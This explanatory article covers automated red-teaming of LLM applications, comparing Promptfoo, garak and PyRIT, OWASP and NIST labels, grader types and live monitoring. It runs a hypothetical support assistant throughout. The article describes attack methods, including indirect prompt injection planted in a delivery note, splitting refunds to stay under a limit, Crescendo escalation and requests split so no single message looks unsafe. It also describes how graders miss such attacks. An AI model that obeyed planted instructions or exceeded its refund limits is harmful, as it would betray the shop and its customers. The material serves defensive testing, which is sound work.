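# Automated safety testing of LLM applications under OWASP and NIST guidance, and how it compares with human red-teaming

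## What are safety evaluators and red-teaming suites, and why do they cite OWASP and NIST?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies usually offer one to the public as part of an LLM application, such as a customer-service assistant, which combines the model with written instructions, data sources, access rights, software tools and ordinary code. Because these applications respond to natural language, which anyone can write, they can fail in ways that conventional software does not, and companies now test them with automated tools. Many of these tools sort their results under headings from OWASP, a volunteer community concerned with software security, and NIST, a US government standards agency.

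### The application and the model inside it

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant on its website. When a customer asks a question, code around the model fetches the relevant help pages and adds them to the model's input, a step called retrieval. The assistant can also look up customers' orders and issue refunds of up to 100 euros without asking an employee. Because it can issue refunds, it is an agent, meaning an LLM application that can take actions through tools, often over several steps. A tool here is a function in the shop's software that the model can call, such as "find order" or "pay refund".

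The table lists four of the many ways such an assistant can go wrong, each with the nearest category in OWASP's 2026 list of risks. The category names come from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

| Failure | What happens | Part of the application involved | Nearest OWASP category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | A customer writes a command into the delivery note of an order, and the assistant obeys it on reading the order | Order data that the code passes to the model | Prompt injection |
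| Leaked order | The assistant gives one customer another customer's address | Access rights of the order lookup | Sensitive information disclosure |
| Unearned refund | The assistant pays three refunds of 90 euros on one order, each of them under the limit | Refund tool and the rules around it | Excessive agency |
| Invented policy | The assistant promises 60 days for returns where the shop allows 30 | Retrieval, or a guess by the model | Misinformation |

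Prompt injection is input that makes a model depart from its developer's instructions. A customer can type it directly into the chat. The injection is called indirect when it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result, as it does in the delivery note. Injection is possible because the model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's note as one continuous text, and nothing reliably separates what it should obey from what it should only read.

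A tester who sends questions to the bare model will see little of this, because the bare model has no orders to leak and no refund tool to misuse. The leak may not even involve a mistake by the model. If the lookup returns any order whose number a customer types in, an accurate reply can expose another customer's order. Testing the model alone can also report failures that the application prevents. For example, the bare model might agree to refund 500 euros, while the shop's payment code rejects anything above 100.

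For this reason, much of what OWASP recommends makes sense only for a whole application. *AI Red Teaming*, an introductory OWASP page, recommends tests that include injection through retrieved documents and tool outputs, extracting data from documents the system has already processed, and trying to push an agent into unintended actions. For systems of several agents, it also recommends tracing how an injection into one component spreads to another that can act.

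### The testing software

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. People or software can do it, separately or together. OWASP distinguishes AI red teams, which try to get a system to act against its own constraints, from older security red teams, which try to gain access to a system. The outcome is also less clear-cut than a break-in. For example, the support assistant might refuse a planted instruction outright, mention it to the customer, or carry out half of it.

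A red-teaming suite is software that generates attacks, sends them to an application and grades the responses. The application or model under test is the target, and the component that decides whether an attack succeeded is the grader. The grader is one kind of safety evaluator, a program that scores an application's output for a defined failure. An evaluator can miss failures outside its definition, so one that checks for abusive language will pass a polite reply that leaks someone's address. Safety evaluators can also be used outside red-teaming. For example, the shop could run one on every reply the assistant sends, to check for addresses that don't belong to the customer in the chat.

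### Benchmarks, adversarial search and monitoring

The same evaluator can serve in three quite different activities, and the word "testing" tends to cover all of them.

A fixed benchmark is a set of prompts that testers write in advance and give to every model in the same form. This makes the models' scores comparable. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, gives the example of a trial benchmark that the group ML Commons released in April 2024. It had more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm, and Llama Guard, a safety evaluator from Meta, marked the answers. Ofcom points out that such lists are rigid and hard to update. A general list also wouldn't cover one shop's refund rules.

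Adversarial search is red-teaming in the full sense, because the attacker, whether a person or a program, adapts each attack to the last response. Someone who sees the support assistant reject a refund of 300 euros may then ask for 90 euros three times. This can reveal failures that nobody had thought to list, but it also makes results hard to compare. Ofcom counts this among the method's limits because testers tailor their attacks to each model, so two success rates may describe different sets of attacks.

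Monitoring checks live traffic after launch. Users can report bad answers, or staff can read a random sample at regular intervals, a method that Ofcom considers simple but among the least rigorous. An automated evaluator can score every reply instead. Monitoring captures what customers do, including things no tester imagined, but unless the evaluator can block a reply before it is sent, a customer will already have received the bad reply when the failure is discovered. A month without detected failures may also only mean that nobody attacked the application during that time.

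These activities overlap in practice. A suite that runs the same stored attacks against every target works as a benchmark, whatever its maker calls it. NIST separates benchmarks from red-teaming in its online catalogue of measurement methods. It lists CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs for detecting stereotypes, under language-model benchmarks, and it lists tests for the abuse of connected tools under red-teaming.

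### A list, a process and a certificate

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) describes itself as a nonprofit foundation, launched in 2001, with more than 250 local chapters and many community-led projects that write code, documentation and standards. One of them, the GenAI Security Project, publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks. The list first appeared in 2023, and OWASP (2026) issued the current edition in August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the list is meant to help developers, data scientists and security staff decide which risks to address first.

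NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is part of the US Department of Commerce and has no regulatory powers. Its main guidance in this field is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), released in January 2023. NIST's *About The AI RMF* (2025) describes the framework as voluntary and developed through public drafts, comments and workshops. The text may change. In February 2026 the Commerce Department was preparing what a group of trade associations called "targeted modifications", according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). The vocabulary on NIST's web pages has already changed. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super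 Intelligence’*. The two terms have the same scope under the order, so an "SI system" on a NIST page is an AI system.

OWASP's Top 10 is a list of risks, with explanations, attack scenarios and countermeasures. The shop can learn from it that prompt injection deserves attention, but not how many attacks it needs to test its own assistant adequately, or what failure rate it can accept. NIST's AI RMF is a process framework for how an organisation identifies, assesses and manages its risks. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a reference page on software quality, distinguishes it from a fixed set of controls. For the shop, the process would include who set the 100-euro limit, who checks whether the assistant stays within it, and who can switch off the refund tool.

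A certificate is a statement by a competent body that a product or organisation has met set requirements. Neither OWASP nor NIST issues one for LLM applications. OWASP states on a page of its archived wiki that it certifies no products or services and that any vendor who claims an "OWASP certification" is mistaken. OWASP's *Assessment and Certification*, part of a standard for software supply chains, says the same and adds that other firms may sell assurance services if they do not claim official OWASP certification. OWASP's trademark rules also forbid licensees to use the name in a way that suggests it endorses a company or product. These texts are consistent, though OWASP did not write any of them with LLM test reports in mind.

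NIST attaches a disclaimer to its catalogue: listing a method, metric or tool does not mean that NIST endorses it, has validated it or has found it suitable for a given purpose. Modulos' *NIST AI RMF*, a vendor's guide, states that NIST does not certify organisations or products against the AI RMF, and that people who advertise such a certification are referring to private training courses.

So when a tool's report contains the line "Excessive agency: passed", the shop should conclude only that the assistant passed one test, in the grader's judgement. Somebody, usually at the firm that makes the tool, assigned that test to the OWASP category, which is what framework mapping means, and OWASP took no part in the assignment or the grading.

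### Why the tools use these names

The simplest reason to cite OWASP and NIST is that they provide a shared vocabulary. A developer, a security officer and a customer's purchasing department can all look up "sensitive information disclosure" and find the same page. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that security teams use the list as a coverage checklist when they plan red-teaming, and a suite that already sorts its tests by those categories saves them from doing the sorting. The trade associations that wrote to the Commerce Department similarly praised NIST's AI RMF as a "common language". NIST also cites OWASP's 2025 categories in its entries on red-teaming methods, and the 2026 edition of the Top 10 includes mappings to NIST.

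Evaluators also have commercial and legal reasons to cite OWASP and NIST. The law firm Goodwin Procter observes in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) that customers, investors and regulators tend to regard organisations that follow NIST's cybersecurity guidance as more secure and responsible. Modulos adds that some US state laws refer to the AI RMF, and that alignment with the framework can support a defence under one in Texas. Security vendors also have close ties to the OWASP project. In September, OWASP (2026) announced four new corporate sponsors and an expanded directory of security products, which has a separate heading for AI red-teaming. This is not improper, and vendors see many attacks, but some firms are helping to fund the project whose categories appear in their own industry's reports. That is one more reason not to treat a label's popularity as evidence that the test behind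 it is good.

### What people have meant by "red-teaming"

Unlike the OWASP and NIST labels, which at least point to public documents, "red-teaming" has had no fixed reference. The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, when it modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, and computer security later adopted it. A 2023 presidential executive order on AI used the term eight times. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines what people have actually done under that name. It covers six public exercises, including tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and surveys 104 research papers on red-teaming and on jailbreaking, the practice of getting round a model's safeguards.

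The six exercises had little in common. Some organisers chose experts, some recruited crowdworkers or conference visitors, and some used language models to attack other language models. Crowd participants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Time limits affected the findings. Some crowdworkers kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and left harder ones unexamined. The organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and in one of those three they released the full set of 38,961 attacks. All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to hold the model back.

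The research papers varied as much. In 20 of them, people wrote or judged the attacks by hand, and in 42 an AI model helped, typically by generating test cases or looking for errors in the output. Another 14 used a search procedure that altered a prompt until the model failed, and 28 targeted one particular weakness, such as a model's poor grasp of less common languages. Feffer and colleagues also sorted the papers by type of risk. In 69, the risk was one on which reasonable people differ, such as what counts as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with harms that the reviewers thought nobody would accept in any context, such as leaks of private data. The leaked order is the kind of harm those 19 covered. A shop that bought "red-teaming" based on the literature of the time might well have received tests for offensive language instead.

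Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures people. They did not dismiss red-teaming, which in each of the six exercises brought out harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their evidence rests on what companies chose to disclose about models that are now several generations old. It also deals mostly with models, although OpenAI, Mozilla and others had urged NIST to recommend evaluating whole systems as well.

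The review's list of questions for anyone who plans or reads about such an exercise will probably stay useful longer than the rest of it. The questions cover which version of the system the testers examined, what safeguards were in place, what access and resources the testers had, what counted as success, and who was responsible for repairs. For the support assistant, they would include whether the refund tool was connected during the test, whether the attacker could write in the delivery note or only in the chat, and how many tries each attack got.

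An OWASP or NIST label narrows the subject to a kind of failure or task, but it is not enough to answer any of these questions. A company that receives a labelled report still has to find out what each mapped test covers and how far to trust its result.

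## How does an automated red-teaming run work?

What a test result means depends largely on choices the shop and the toolmaker make before testing starts. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, a walkthrough by a security consultancy, describes a setup in which language models act as the target, attacker and grader. Simpler suites replace the attacker model with a stored list of prompts, or the grader model with a keyword search of the replies.

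### One test, step by step

Suppose the shop sets up a copy of its support assistant with test customers, test orders and a payment ledger that moves no real money. One test order is for a kettle that cost 95 euros. The shop's rules cap total refunds on an order at what the customer paid, but the payment code checks only that each refund is no more than 100 euros. The table shows how one test moves through the run, using invented messages and numbers.

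| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the application | What the shop's staff know about the assistant | "Helps customers with their orders. May refund up to 100 euros at a time, and never more than the customer paid." |
| 2. Choose failure types | The suite's catalogue | Refund abuse, among others |
| 3. Generate attack goals | The description and the failure type | "Get more than 95 euros back for the kettle" |
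| 4. Transform or escalate | The goal | An opening message about a dent in the kettle |
| 5. Send to the target | The opening message, from a test customer's account | A reply that confirms a refund of 90 euros, and a matching entry in the ledger |
| 6. Grade | The goal and the response | Goal not reached, so the suite goes back to step 4 and reports a broken handle. The assistant pays another 90 euros, and the grader marks a success |
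| 7. Aggregate | All the graded attempts | "Refund abuse: 6 of 40 goals reached" |

The description in the first step affects every later step. In Promptfoo, a widely used open-source suite, the user enters it in a field called "purpose", which helps steer the generation of attacks, according to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*. If the shop's description omits the rule that refunds must not exceed the price, the attacker model has little basis for requesting a second refund, and a grader that works from the same text has no basis for flagging one.

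The user also has to specify a target for the attacks. Promptfoo's *Architecture* mentions more than 30 types of target, including a web interface that accepts requests, a browser that the suite operates as a customer would, and a model on its own. Only the first two would include the shop's refund tool.

In Promptfoo, a plugin is a module that generates attacks for one kind of failure. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 of them. One covers order fraud and abuse of refund policies, and another tests whether a user can access someone else's records. Others, such as those for drug dosages or housing discrimination, would be of no use to a shop. Promptfoo recommends starting with a limited set, since each plugin adds running time and model calls. A user can also write a policy in plain language and have Promptfoo generate attacks on it, which is probably the most direct way to test a rule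 like the 30-day return period.

Attack goals can come from a dataset or from a model. Promptfoo's dataset plugins take ready-made prompts from research collections, so they work like the fixed benchmarks in the previous section. Other plugins use a model to write new attacks based on the application's purpose. The kettle goal could only come from this second kind of plugin.

In Promptfoo, a strategy determines how an attack reaches the target. Some strategies change only how a message is written, for example by replacing letters with similar-looking digits. Others run a loop in which the suite sends an attack, grades the response and, if the attack failed, writes a new one based on the earlier attempts. The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the suite reaches its maximum number of attempts, called the attempt budget. Readers need to know this budget to interpret the success rate.

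Because a model can answer the same message differently each time, one refusal doesn't prove much. NVIDIA's garak, another open-source suite, therefore collects ten outputs for each prompt by default. When an application has tools, an attempt can also change the data that later attempts depend on. If the kettle order still carries two refunds from an earlier attempt, the assistant may refuse the next attempt for a reason unrelated to the attack, so the shop has to reset its test data between attempts.

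The final report can differ between tools. Promptfoo lists each finding with its type, severity, attack method and suggested repairs. A line of garak's results ends in a fraction such as 840/840, which means that all 840 outputs seemed acceptable. At ten outputs per prompt, those outputs would come from 84 different prompts. A "success rate" can refer to the attacker or the application, so readers have to check which is meant. In the table above, it refers to the attacker, but NVISO reports a "73.3% success rate" that, judging by the context, means the share of tests the application passed.

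NVISO's figure comes from a small run against a chatbot that the firm had deliberately made weak. The chatbot had three tools, for looking up the weather, fetching documents and sending emails, all of which returned made-up data. Ordinary users were supposed to have only the weather tool, but nothing in the code enforced this. The application passed the user's role to the model and relied on the model to refuse the rest. NVISO ran three of Promptfoo's access-control plugins against the chatbot, and the grader passed 93.33% of the tests. NVISO then read the results and found a failure that the grader had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%.

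These percentages fit a run of 15 tests, with 14 passes before the manual review and 13 after it. In a run that small, one grading mistake changes the pass rate by almost seven percentage points. NVISO repeated the run with a strategy that keeps rewriting failed attacks, and the pass rate after manual corrections fell to 73.3%, or 11 of 15. NVISO cautions that the results depend heavily on the target and that a strategy won't always find more successful attacks. Two more successful attacks in 15 tests are also weak evidence of how much the rewriting helped.

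### How the main tools differ

Promptfoo, garak and Microsoft's PyRIT divide the work differently. In garak, a probe generates the attacks and a detector checks the outputs for a particular failure. Each probe comes with a list of suitable detectors, so users don't have to set up the grading separately. By default, garak runs all its standard probes. Most of its instructions cover testing models, but it can also test a complete application through a web interface.

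Many of garak's probes use fixed prompts, including a sample from a research collection of prompts that tend to produce abusive language, while others adapt. The adaptive probe most relevant to the support assistant's problems is Agent Breaker, which attacks agents through their tools. It reads a description of the tools, or asks the agent to list them, and has an attacker model look for weaknesses in each. The attacker model then writes an attack and improves it after every failure, with up to five attempts per tool by default. This probe is off unless the user selects it, so a shop that ran garak with its standard settings could get a long report that included no attempt to misuse the refund tool.

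PyRIT is more like a construction kit for security teams. Its parts, which Microsoft designed to be swappable, include attacks, converters that alter prompts, targets, scorers (its name for graders) and a memory that stores the results. One attack can involve several targets. To test indirect prompt injection, for example, PyRIT can place a file in a storage account that the application later reads from. The shop could test its delivery notes in the same way, using one target to write a note into a test order and another to ask the assistant an ordinary question. Microsoft notes that PyRIT also has a graphical interface for people who want to attack a system by hand, so a PyRIT result doesn't necessarily come from an automated attack.

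Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* covers two ways to run an attack over several messages. In an adaptive attack, a second model reads each response and writes the next message. Microsoft recommends using a model without content moderation for this, since a moderated one may refuse to write attacks. One adaptive method, Crescendo, starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. Another, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, develops several versions of a prompt at once and drops the weak ones. A scripted attack, which needs no second model, sends a fixed series of messages or splits a request into pieces so that no single message looks unsafe. According to Microsoft, multi-turn attacks tend to produce harmful output more reliably than single messages do, but they require more requests.

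An attack can therefore use several turns without adapting, as PyRIT's scripts do, or adapt across separate conversations, as Agent Breaker does by starting a new one for every attempt. If the shop's assistant grants a second refund only after a friendly exchange about the first, it might withstand Agent Breaker but fail against Crescendo. For continuous conversations, garak has a separate probe called GOAT, which keeps one history of the attacker model's reasoning and another of the messages the target has seen.

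| Tool | Names of the main parts | Fixed prompts | Attacks that adapt to responses | Conversations of several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Plugins, strategies, targets | Yes, from research datasets | Yes, until success or a maximum number of attempts | Yes, with some strategies |
| garak | Probes, detectors | Yes, in many probes | Yes, in some probes, such as Agent Breaker | Yes, in some probes, such as GOAT |
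| PyRIT | Attacks, converters, targets, scorers | Yes, singly or as a script | Yes, with a second model | Yes, scripted or adaptive |

Microsoft has also built a cloud service, the Azure AI Red Teaming Agent, on PyRIT. DeepTeam is a smaller open-source tool for attacking models and agents from Python code. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) dates DeepTeam's latest numbered release to November 2025, though the tool's developers were still changing the code in autumn 2026.

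Promptfoo and garak also group tests by OWASP category, and Promptfoo offers a NIST preset. These groupings don't change how a test runs, so the assistant receives the same refund attack whether the user selects it by name or through an OWASP category.

### What each kind of grader can see

According to garak's *Understanding detectors*, the tool's probes often generate tens of thousands of outputs. People can often tell when a model has gone wrong, but with this many outputs, software has to do most of the checking. The methods range from a simple word search to assessment by a second language model. The *Evaluators Reference* for IBM's ARES suite lists both, along with specialised detectors, some of which come from garak.

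A string or pattern match looks for particular characters. It works best when the attack determines what a failure will look like. For example, the shop could plant a harmless instruction in a delivery note that tells the assistant to end its reply with the word "pineapple". If the word appears, the assistant has probably obeyed the note. The check takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But it will also flag an assistant that mentions the word while warning the customer about the note, and it will miss one that obeys some other instruction in the note. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* similarly notes that detectors searching for a fixed marker can miss successful attacks in which the marker never appears.

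The string match can also search for phrases that signal a refusal and count every other reply as a successful attack. This is useful when nobody can predict the wording of a harmful answer. It works poorly for the support assistant, which could respond to an attack by asking for the order number. The test would count that harmless reply as a successful attack because it contains no refusal.

A trained classifier is a smaller model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories. One of garak's classifiers was trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples to recognise refusals. A classifier can recognise wording that a list of phrases would miss, and it costs less to run than a large language model. But it can only detect the categories it was trained on. If the assistant pays out 90 euros and then declines to discuss the matter further, a refusal classifier may well detect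 only the refusal.

A language model can grade more flexibly by applying a rubric, a written instruction that defines pass and fail, to the conversation. Databricks' *LLM-based scorers* recommends starting with pass-or-fail criteria in ordinary language because they are easy to explain to colleagues. For the shop, one criterion could be "Fail if the assistant confirms refunds that add up to more than the customer paid." A word search could not apply this rule, because the grader has to find the price and the two refunds in the conversation and compare the refunds' total with the price.

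The results depend heavily on the wording of the rubric. garak has one language-model detector that checks whether the target refused, and another that checks whether the response contains harmful content that serves the attacker's goal. If a target agrees to help but supplies nothing harmful, the refusal detector counts a hit, while the content detector marks the response as safe. Two reports on the same conversations could therefore show different failure rates, even if both graders followed their instructions perfectly.

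The choice of grader model can matter too. garak's developers recommend using different models as attacker, target and grader in the GOAT probe, because a model that fills several roles may miss successful attacks. By default, however, Agent Breaker uses the same open-weight OpenAI model to write the attacks and judge them, though users can change this.

These graders usually work from text, which is a serious limitation when the target is an agent. The detector for Agent Breaker receives the name of the attacked tool, the suspected weakness, the attack and the agent's reply. The grader model then decides whether the attack worked, and garak counts a partial success as a success if the model is confident enough. The detector never checks what the tool did. The grader may therefore report a break when the assistant claims to have paid a refund that it never paid, and may miss one when the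 assistant pays the refund but says only that a colleague will be in touch.

NVISO's run contains a mild example of this. The grader failed one response because it "claims to have retrieved and shared real content" from a confidential spreadsheet. But a model can also make up the contents of a document it never opened, and the grader couldn't have told which had happened from the reply alone. A company needs to know which it was to decide what to repair, because a real retrieval means the access rights are wrong, while invented content means the model makes things up.

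Checking the system's state avoids this problem, because the grader examines the ledger, the order database or the outgoing mail instead of the conversation. For the kettle, the grader adds up the refunds on the test order and compares the sum with 95 euros. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes a public example, in which GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI trains to find prompt injections, attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved its three goals, which were to cut the price of one item to 50 cents, list an expensive new item at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. Each would leave a record that anyone could check without interpreting the agent's replies.

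State checks have gaps too. The assistant's false promise of a 60-day return period isn't recorded in the ledger, so only a grader that reads the reply can catch it. A check also covers only the records its writer included. Because shops store refunds in different places, a shop will probably have to write its own check, which it can add to PyRIT as a custom scorer. The work is probably worth it for an agent that can spend money, alongside a language model that reads the same conversations for false promises and leaks.

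### Evaluators on live traffic

After launch, the shop can use some of the same evaluators on messages from actual customers, but with less information. In a test, the grader can use the attacker's goal. garak's probes can attach that goal to each attempt, and the detector for harmful content compares the response with it. A customer's message about a dented kettle has no goal attached, so the evaluator has to look for general signs of trouble, and most reports of dents will be true.

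The evaluator's placement also limits what it can catch. Promptfoo's Guardrails interface checks user inputs for security risks and can also identify personal data and harmful content. A check on customers' chat messages would miss an instruction in a delivery note unless the shop sent the order data through the same check. An evaluator that reads one message at a time can also miss a problem spread across several messages, since each of two 90-euro refunds looks acceptable on its own.

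Time and money also limit the choice of evaluator. A test run can continue overnight, but a customer is waiting for each live reply. A word search adds almost no delay, while a large language model that checks every reply adds its own response time and a second fee to each message. The shop could use the slower evaluator to check conversations afterwards, but then the shop couldn't block a bad reply before the customer saw it.

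Many evaluators produce a score, and the shop has to decide what score should trigger action and what that action should be. If the evaluator blocks replies, a low threshold will stop more leaks but also more harmless answers, and customers will notice. If it only flags replies for staff, each false alarm takes an employee's time. If an assistant sends 10,000 replies a day and the evaluator flags 1% of them, staff will have 100 to review every day. A shop might reasonably block replies with high scores and flag those with middling ones.

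A model's actions can justify a stricter check than its text. Version 0.17.0 of NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for placing checks around a model, adds a way to intercept the model's tool calls and then store or forward them, according to its *Release Notes*. The shop could use such a feature to hold every refund until a few lines of ordinary code have added up the earlier refunds on the order. For this rule, the code would be faster and more reliable than any evaluator judging whether the customer sounds honest.

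### Who owns the tools

Promptfoo started in 2024 as an independent company. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring the firm and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for creating and running AI agents in companies. The deal had not yet closed, but Promptfoo now describes itself in its code repository as part of OpenAI. The open-source version remains available under the permissive MIT licence. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the company's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised that it would continue to support models from many providers. They also said that teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, rely on it.

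The other two tools in the comparison also belong to large technology companies. Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024 (Microsoft, 2024), and NVIDIA develops garak (Aracan, 2026, *Red team your AI model with garak*, Red Hat's developer site). Companies have also been buying smaller commercial suppliers. According to Agent Security Index, the security company Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025, and the software company Anaconda announced its purchase of Enkrypt AI in August 2026.

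OpenAI has the most obvious conflict of interest, because it makes GPT and now owns Promptfoo. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications* shows users how to run the same attacks against GPT, Claude and Llama and compare the results. OpenAI will also supply both the platform on which companies build their agents and the built-in tests of those agents, and a report full of failures could put customers off the platform. It also has a commercial interest in the testing itself. OpenAI's *Red teaming* page refers developers to the free version of Promptfoo and offers large customers a managed service.

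The results could become skewed unintentionally. OpenAI trains its models on attacks that GPT-Red discovers, and it keeps GPT-Red separate from its released products so that real adversaries don't gain its attack skills. If Promptfoo's attacks came to resemble the ones used in that training, OpenAI's models would have an advantage over competitors' models that weren't trained on them. Nothing in the announcements indicates that this has happened. OpenAI also has good reason to want an honest test, since a failure that customers discover in use would embarrass it more than one in a report.

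Open-source code offers some protection, but only for the parts that users can inspect. In the free edition of Promptfoo, many plugins, including most for harmful content and many for security, rely on the company's remote service to generate attacks. The MIT licence doesn't let users see how that service chooses them. A competitor of OpenAI might also hesitate to send a description of its unreleased product to a service that OpenAI owns. garak raises a similar but milder concern, because its language-model graders run on NVIDIA's NIM service by default, though users can select another provider.

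A company can reduce its dependence on any one of these owners fairly cheaply by saving the attacks from a run, having a grader model from another developer mark the same responses, and reading the conversations on which the two graders disagree. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, from a toolkit for building agents, recommends keeping the attacks that worked as a permanent set of tests for later versions. If the company stores them in a plain format, it can keep using them after changing tools. A second grader won't reveal attacks that the first tool never generated, so a company comparing two competing models should also run a test suite from a vendor that sells neither of them.

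## Which OWASP risks can automated tests check?

Some of OWASP's ten risks show up in an application's replies to a red-teaming suite. Others depend on things the suite can't check by sending messages, such as where a model file came from or what access rights a database account has. Suites also offer tests under the names of these risks, so anyone reading the results needs to know which tests observe the risk itself and which observe something loosely associated with it.

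### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

OWASP dates the current Top 10 for LLM Applications to 3 August 2026. Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure are still first and second, as in the 2025 edition, but the other eight all changed places. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Unbounded consumption, which includes runaway computing costs, rose from tenth to sixth, and improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth.

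Some of this movement comes from a new method. Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, the project also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers to read the records and found that 6,639 of them, or 86%, had enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson, a founder of the project, gave these figures in an article by the security company ReversingLabs. The practitioners' vote makes up three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents one quarter. The project's leaders wanted to prevent one noisy year of data from outweighing the votes of hundreds of practitioners, while still letting a wide gap between the vote and the incident data move a risk up or down.

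Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have fallen outside the top ten if incidents alone had decided the ranking. The list's authors, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, argue that teams fight injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database, which they call a "defense effect". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by a company that sells security testing, goes further and treats the low count as a sign that the defences work.

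The count can't establish that. It would be just as low if attackers seldom tried injection, or if the classifiers recorded an injection that exposed an address only as a data exposure. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with OWASP's view of the defences. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, from a security training company, reports that OWASP's advice on injection begins by saying that no reliable prevention exists. Wilson adds that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Both views could be right if companies mostly limit what a deceived model can do, so that many injections succeed without causing reportable harm. To find out, OWASP would need to know how many attacks were attempted, which a collection of incidents doesn't show.

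A simpler reason to keep prompt injection first is that it can lead to several of the other risks. One planted delivery note might cause the shop's support assistant to leak an address or pay a refund. This follows from how models read their input and doesn't depend on any incident count. But it also means the list ranks causes alongside consequences, so its order is a poor guide to how many tests each risk needs.

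The disagreement over misinformation ran the other way. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells red-teaming software. It ended up seventh. The record may be biased here too, because any customer can spot and publicise a false answer, whereas establishing an injection may take an investigation. Even so, an assistant that explains the returns policy all day has far more chances to invent a rule than to meet an attacker, so it would be sensible for the shop to test for invented rules more heavily than seventh place suggests.

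### What the tests can observe

The table grades the tests now available for each risk. A test measures a risk directly if it can cause the failure and observe it, and partly if it can do so for only some forms of the failure. A proxy test looks for a symptom that often has other causes, or that may be absent when the risk is present. The grades, which are not OWASP's, apply to a test suite that can exchange messages with the application and place content where the application will read it, but cannot inspect its code, accounts or suppliers.

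| Risk, in 2026 order | 2025 number | What a test through the chat can show | What people have to inspect | How tests measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | LLM01 | Whether the assistant obeys a typed or planted instruction | Which data outsiders can write to, and what a deceived model could reach | Directly, for the attacks tried |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | LLM02 | Whether a reply contains data the user shouldn't see | Logs, tool calls, access rights | Partly |
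| 3. Excessive agency | LLM06 | Whether someone can talk the assistant into a forbidden action | Tools, the accounts behind them, approval steps | Partly |
| 4. Supply chain | LLM03 | Whether behaviour changed after an upgrade | Origin and integrity of models, data and software | By proxy |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | LLM04 | Strange or false answers | Data sources, who can change them, training records | By proxy |
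| 6. Unbounded consumption | LLM10 | Whether the application accepts very long or repeated requests | Spending caps, time limits, usage bills | Partly |
| 7. Misinformation | LLM09 | Whether answers contradict known facts | Source documents, and what other software does with the answers | Directly, where the tester knows the answer |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | LLM07 | Whether a reply reveals the developer's instructions | Whether those instructions contain anything secret | Partly |
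| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM08 | Whether a reply contains text from someone else's documents | Access controls inside the search index | Partly |
| 10. Improper output handling | LLM05 | Whether the model writes potentially dangerous code | Every place the output goes, and how it is treated there | By proxy |

Respan similarly says that some categories can be tested just by talking to the agent, while supply chain and poisoning require access to the systems that build the application and take in its data. The shop example makes this boundary easier to see in practice.

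To test for sensitive information disclosure, a suite can log in as one test customer and ask about another customer's order. If the reply contains the second customer's address, it directly shows the leak. But the 2026 entry also covers many other channels, including the arguments a model passes to its tools, its written reasoning, stored logs and response times. For example, an assistant might send customers' full addresses to a parcel-tracking service that needs only an order number. Every chat reply may look fine, so a tester would have to read the tool calls to notice the leak.

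The leaked data may also come from the model's training data rather than from the shop. HackerDNA mentions a November 2023 attack that made OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo reproduce more than 10,000 memorised training examples for about 200 dollars. A grader that compares replies with the shop's customer records wouldn't recognise such text.

OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes. A tool may be able to do more than its job requires, the account behind it may have too many rights, or a serious action may go ahead without anyone's approval. All three depend on how developers set up the application, so a reviewer can look for them before running any attacks. For example, the shop's order lookup might connect to the database with an account that can also delete orders. If the assistant has no tool for deleting, none of the suite's attacks will delete anything, and the test will pass. The unneeded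 permission becomes dangerous when a developer later gives the assistant a more flexible database tool.

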